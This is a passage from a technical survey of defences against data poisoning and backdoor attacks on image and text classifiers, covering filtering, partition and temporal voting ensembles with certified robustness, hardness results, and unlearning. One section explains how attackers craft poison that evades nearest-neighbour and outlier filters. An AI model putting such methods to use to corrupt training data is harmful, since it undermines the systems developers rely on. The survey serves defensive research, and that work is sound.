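| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 46.2 | 10.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94.5–95.2 | 90.2–94.7 | 90.5–94.3 | 92.8–94.9 | 45.9–55.1 |

FLARE stopped the attacks but ruined the classifier's accuracy. SAGE kept the classifier accurate, but the three "Wicked" attacks still succeeded 27 to 46 percent of the time, which would be far too often for a door lock.

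Finding the first two poison images may be the hardest step. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of the poison images whose pixels had changed but whose labels were correct. If 1 percent of a collection is poison, an inspector who catches 14 percent of it has to look at about 1,400 images to find two. The images the inspector passes as clean must also be clean, and Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if one isn't. When they picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of a few hundred.

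SAGE relies on the undiscovered poison resembling the poison already found. An attacker could make the poison images more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues call this a basic weakness but haven't tested it.

### Poison designed to pass a filter

Koh and colleagues found that none of the older attacks they tried could get past their five filters, then built three attacks that could.

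An attacker can evade the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poison examples close together. The filter deletes an example that is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. If the attacker adds six nearly identical examples, each has five others close by, so all six can pass even when they are far from the clean data.

The other idea is to treat the filter as a constraint in the attacker's optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the most damaging poison that the filter would accept. Consider the nearest-mean classifier again, with ten A images around 2 and ten B images around 8. If the developer deletes any A image more than 4 from the class mean, the filter removes a poison image of value 20 but accepts five of value 6, which still move the boundary from 5 to about 5.67. The poison can also shift the class mean that the filter uses. A single image of value 8 would be deleted, but five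 of them raise the mean of A to 4, so they are exactly 4 from the mean and the filter keeps them.

Two of the attacks start from a bad model and search for examples that would lead training to it, so the attacker doesn't have to fully retrain a model for every change to the poison. Gradient canceling later took the same approach. The attacker can require the bad model to fit the poison well, so a filter that deletes examples with a high loss may not catch the poison either.

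Despite the filters, adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3 to 24 percent on spam and ordinary email, and from 12 to 29 percent on film reviews. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The figures don't apply to deep image networks, because the tests used text and simple classifiers, but the reasoning applies to any filter whose rule the attacker can work out. Koh and colleagues add that a person might still notice examples that pass an automatic check.

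They also warn against defending with regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so limits the effect of any single example. But a classifier with less freedom can't fit a few poison examples separately, and may shift its whole boundary to accommodate them.

### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned images without trying to find them. The method divides the training images into k separate parts, trains one model on each part and classifies each new image by a vote of the models. A poisoned image can affect only the model whose part contains it.

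The program has to assign each image to a part without looking at the other images. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the part number. If the program instead assigned images to the parts in turn, one extra image at the front could move all the others into different parts. Each model's training also has to be fully repeatable, with a fixed image order and starting point, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

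Suppose 250 models vote, and 150 choose "dog", 60 choose "fish" and 40 choose other classes. In the worst case, one added or removed image switches one model from dog to fish, which cuts the lead of 90 by 2. After 45 such changes, the vote is 105 to 105. The answer therefore withstands 45 changes if the program settles ties in favour of "dog", and 44 if it settles them in favour of "fish". In general, the number is

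⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie goes against the leader and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one image and adds another, possibly in a different part. The dog's lead would withstand 22 altered images.

The proof covers every attack within the limit, including methods nobody has invented yet. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given number of changes. The last column of the table shows the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50 percent.

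| Collection | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model, % | Accuracy of the vote, % | Changes withstood by half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20 | 44.52 | – |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |

More models allow a larger lead in the vote but leave each model with fewer images to learn from. Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn usefully from 50 images. On CIFAR-10, the best result guarantees the classification of half of the test images against nine changes to the training set, or 0.018 percent of it. The vote is right about 70 percent of the time, while the undefended networks in Han and colleagues' tests reached about 95 percent. A developer would give up about 25 points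 of accuracy for a guarantee against nine images, but the attacks in earlier sections commonly used 50 to 500. The vote may withstand many more than nine in practice, because the proof assumes that every poison image switches a vote in the most harmful way.

Certificates are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images, ignoring their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data to learn to separate the classes. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02 percent, and the classifications of half the test images were certified to withstand 392 false labels. The method would suit a company that collects its own photographs but hires outsiders to label them. It offers no guarantee against someone who adds or alters images.

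The vote can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof still applies when the test image carries a trigger, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. If models trained on the clean images would classify a picture of a dog with a sticker as a dog by a lead of 90 votes, no set of 44 added images can make the ensemble classify it as a fish.

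### Improving the certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a way to get stronger guarantees by using each image to train several models. The method splits the training images into small subsets and combines these into overlapping groups. Each poison image reaches a fixed set of models, but some of them may already vote for the runner-up class, so the image can do less harm than a simple count of affected models would suggest.

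Further improvement of this kind may be limited. If a model needs n images to be reliable, N images are enough to train N/n models, and their vote can withstand at most N/(2n) changes. With 50,000 images and 1,000 per model, the limit is 25 changes. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few images as possible. A constant factor can matter a great deal in practice, but the result suggests that developers will gain most from models that need fewer images.

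A simple vote count also assumes that one false label is enough to switch any model's answer, however robust the model is. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) presents a method that takes each model's robustness into account. If switching a model took three false labels instead of one, the answer with a lead of 90 votes would withstand 137 false labels instead of 45. The method computes exact certificates for sufficiently wide networks, and its vote gave stronger guarantees with notably few parts. It covers only false labels, and equally good certificates for networks of ordinary width remain future work.

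Another approach trains many models on random samples of the images or adds random noise to the pixels. Levine and Feizi report that an early version, tested on two MNIST digits, could guarantee answers only against changes equivalent to 2 pixels across the whole training set of 13,007 images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) combines noise with random sampling, using 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because it relies on random samples, its guarantees have a chance of being wrong, which the experiments set at 0.1 percent. Sampling without noise gave the highest accuracy when there was no attack.

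All these methods take a lot of computing power to run. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that a developer may have to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for every prediction, and collect potentially thousands of times as much data as one classifier needs.

### Limiting when poison can enter

A certificate that covers only nine poisoned images is of little use if the attacker can post a thousand. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore limits the attack by time instead of by number of images. The method assumes that every training example has a reliable date, such as the day the developer first saw it. An attacker can choose when to submit poisoned images but can't backdate them.

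Two measures describe the timing of a poisoning attack. *Earliness* is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and *duration* is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. A limit on either one does not restrict how many examples the attacker can poison.

Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains a new model in each period, for instance every month, on the data from the last n periods. It classifies images by a vote of the latest k models. An attack that began τ months ago can have affected only the last τ models. Each month's data go into n models, so an attack that lasts τ months can affect τ + n − 1 models, which is more than τ when n is above 1.

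Suppose 24 monthly models vote, with 20 correct and the four oldest all predicting the same wrong class. If an attack began eight months ago, the 16 older models are unaffected and vote 12 to 4 for the right class. Even if the attacker controls all eight newer models, the vote is at worst a 12 to 12 tie. The result therefore stays correct however much data was poisoned in the last eight months if ties go to the right class, or in the last seven if they don't.

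Wang and Feizi tested this on news headlines from 2012 to 2017, not on images. The models sorted headlines into 41 categories. An undefended model trained on the latest month was right 54.09 percent of the time, and a vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote provably withstood attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

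The method takes little compute to train, because the developer trains only one new model per period and reuses the old ones. But even if all 24 models agree, 12 months of poisoning can change the predictions of half of them, so no certificate can cover an attack that began more than a year ago. An attacker who adds a few images a month for two years is therefore not covered, and such slow poisoning is a natural choice against a system that keeps learning.

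### Attackers who adapt at every step

Temporal aggregation protects a series of separately trained models, but it does not protect one model that learns online while an attacker reacts to its updates. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed what they believe is the first general method for certifying a system against such an attacker.

They assume that each new example is poison with a fixed probability ε and that the attacker must choose it from a limited set. Apart from that, the attacker may know everything and follow any strategy. The certificate limits the attacker's average gain over a long run. For any function λ of the model's parameters θ, that average is at most

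the largest value of E[λ(θ_new)] + gain(θ) − λ(θ)

over all parameters θ and all permitted poison. Here gain(θ) is whatever the attacker wants to maximise, and E[λ(θ_new)] is the expected value of λ after the next update. The formula works because λ can't rise forever once the system has settled down. Over a long run its rises and falls cancel, which leaves only the gain. The skill lies in choosing a λ that makes the limit low.

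A running average in one dimension shows how this works. Let D be the distance by which the average has drifted from the true mean, and let each new example count for a share η of the new average. The attacker's examples lie at most R from the true mean, and honest ones are centred on it. If the attacker places an example at z, the expected new drift is (1 − η)D + ηεz. Take the drift itself as the gain, and let λ(D) = D/η. The expression becomes

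[(1 − η)D + ηεz] / η + D − D/η = εz

which is at most εR. With 5 percent poison and R = 2, the average drift is therefore at most 0.1, however cleverly the attacker reacts.

Kloft and Laskov's limit on drift was slightly higher because their system compared each new sample with the current centre, which the attacker had already moved. Here the permitted region stays fixed. A face-recognition system could benefit similarly by comparing every new picture with the original enrolment data. However, like Kloft and Laskov's limit, the certificate assumes that poisoned examples arrive at random among honest ones.

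Bose and colleagues derived certificates for averages in many dimensions and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned. The damage from the attacks they tried always stayed below the certified limit. They also used the certificates to choose the training step size and regularisation strength, and found that a poor choice left the classifier vulnerable.

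No certificates exist yet for deep networks that keep learning, and Bose and colleagues leave them to future work. The step-by-step guarantee limits average damage over a long period, so it doesn't ensure that a system will refuse a particular stranger on a particular day. The gap is smaller for face templates, because only the centroid moves and the method could in principle limit how far it drifts. The method wouldn't cover a matcher that accepts a face close to any single stored sample.

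### Why exact robustness is hard to compute

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the smallest number of false labels needed to change one of a classifier's answers is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers with two classes. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of label changes, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that researchers have been unable to solve quickly despite decades of effort.

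The proof turns vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover starts with a graph, which is a set of points, some joined by lines. The task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. For each point i, Gupta and colleagues create a training example with the label −1 and the score wᵢ, which is a single weight. For each line between points i and j, they create an example with the label +1 and the score wᵢ + wⱼ + u, where u is one extra weight. The target's score is u alone, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

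If u is negative and both points keep their label, wᵢ and wⱼ are negative too, so the line's score can't be positive. For every line, the attacker must therefore change the label of the line itself or of at least one of its ends. Changing an end instead of the line never increases the total number of changes, so the minimum number of label changes equals the minimum number of points in the vertex-cover problem. For a triangle, both numbers are 2.

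The printed proof has a gap because it lets the classifier add a constant to every score but then treats that constant as zero. With all weights at 5 and a constant of −10, the points and the target score −5 and the lines score 5, so the attacker gets the desired answer without changing a label. Adding enough examples with the label +1 and all features set to zero closes the gap by forcing the constant to be at least zero.

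The exact number is infeasible to compute for large collections, so Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small groups, find the exact number for each group and add up the results. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong. Relabelling those examples would make the whole collection fit that classifier.

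The two limits are often far apart. For pullovers and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, with 10,800 training images, the average upper limit was about 1,390 labels and the average lower limit was 0.01. The upper limit also includes the images that a linear classifier would misclassify without any attack. For the handwritten digits 4 and 0, with 1,404 training images, the average upper limit was about 11. In one case, two false labels were enough for some linear classifier to fit the data and classify a 0 as a 4.

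Ordinary training might not find such a classifier, however. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels behind the upper limit and trained again, the new classifier gave the target the attacker's answer 98 percent of the time for clothing but only 17 percent for digits. A small number is therefore a sign that an answer may be fragile, but it doesn't prove that an attack would work.

### Undoing the damage

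If a developer finds poisoned images after a model is already in use, deleting them doesn't repair the model, because its parameters still reflect them. Retraining from scratch on a trusted copy of the data removes their influence completely, provided the copy is clean. *Machine unlearning* methods aim for the same result with less computation.

Such shortcuts need testing against more than one kind of poison. As described earlier, a little extra training on clean images nearly eliminated the BadNets backdoor but left DSA's mostly intact.

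Deep Partition Aggregation makes exact removal much faster. If the developer finds one poison image, they need to retrain only the model for its part, and the result is the same as if the image had never been there. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, retraining one takes about 1.5 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 75 minutes for all of them. If the poison is spread across all 50 parts, the developer still has to retrain every model.

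Rolling back to an earlier version is simpler still, but the developer has to know how far to go. This is difficult with gradual poisoning, since the early images may have looked harmless. Wang and Feizi point out that their calculation also works on data that may already contain poison. If the vote for a suspicious answer would withstand any attack begun in the last eight months, no such attack can have caused it, and the developer has to look further back. With temporal aggregation, they can drop the models from the suspect months and keep the rest, though they also lose all genuine changes from those months.

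A developer can also hold new images back for a while before training on them. Wang and Feizi argue that slowing an attack down gives detection methods more data, and that reversing its effects quickly could eventually make poisoning hardly worth the effort. They didn't test either idea. A delay makes the system slower to follow real changes, which can reduce its accuracy. In their data set of news headlines, a model trained on the latest month classified 59 percent of world news correctly, while one trained on the latest twelve months classified only about 26 percent correctly.

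The table compares the main defences. The accuracy costs are rough, because the tests used different networks.

| Defence | Attack covered | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filters | Poison that looks unusual | The attacker hasn't designed the poison to pass | Some clean images lost |
| Spectral signatures | Backdoors whose images stand apart in feature space | Poison makes up a fair share of its class | Training twice, and some clean images lost |
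| SAGE | Clean-label targeted attacks and backdoors | Experts have found some of the poison, and the rest resembles it | Expert checks, and up to 2% of the images in the targeted tests on CIFAR-10 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Any added, removed or altered images, up to a proven number | The number of changes stays within the limit | About 25 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and many models to run |
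| The same, with features learned from all images | False labels, up to a proven number | The images themselves are genuine | About 5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Temporal aggregation | Any amount of poison within a limited time | Dates are reliable | Many models to run, some of them out of date |
| Step-by-step certificates | Attackers who adapt to each update | Poison arrives at random, at a known rate | Available only for averages and linear classifiers |
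| Retraining or rollback | Poison the model has already learned | A clean copy exists, or the start of the attack is known | Computing time, or the loss of genuine updates |
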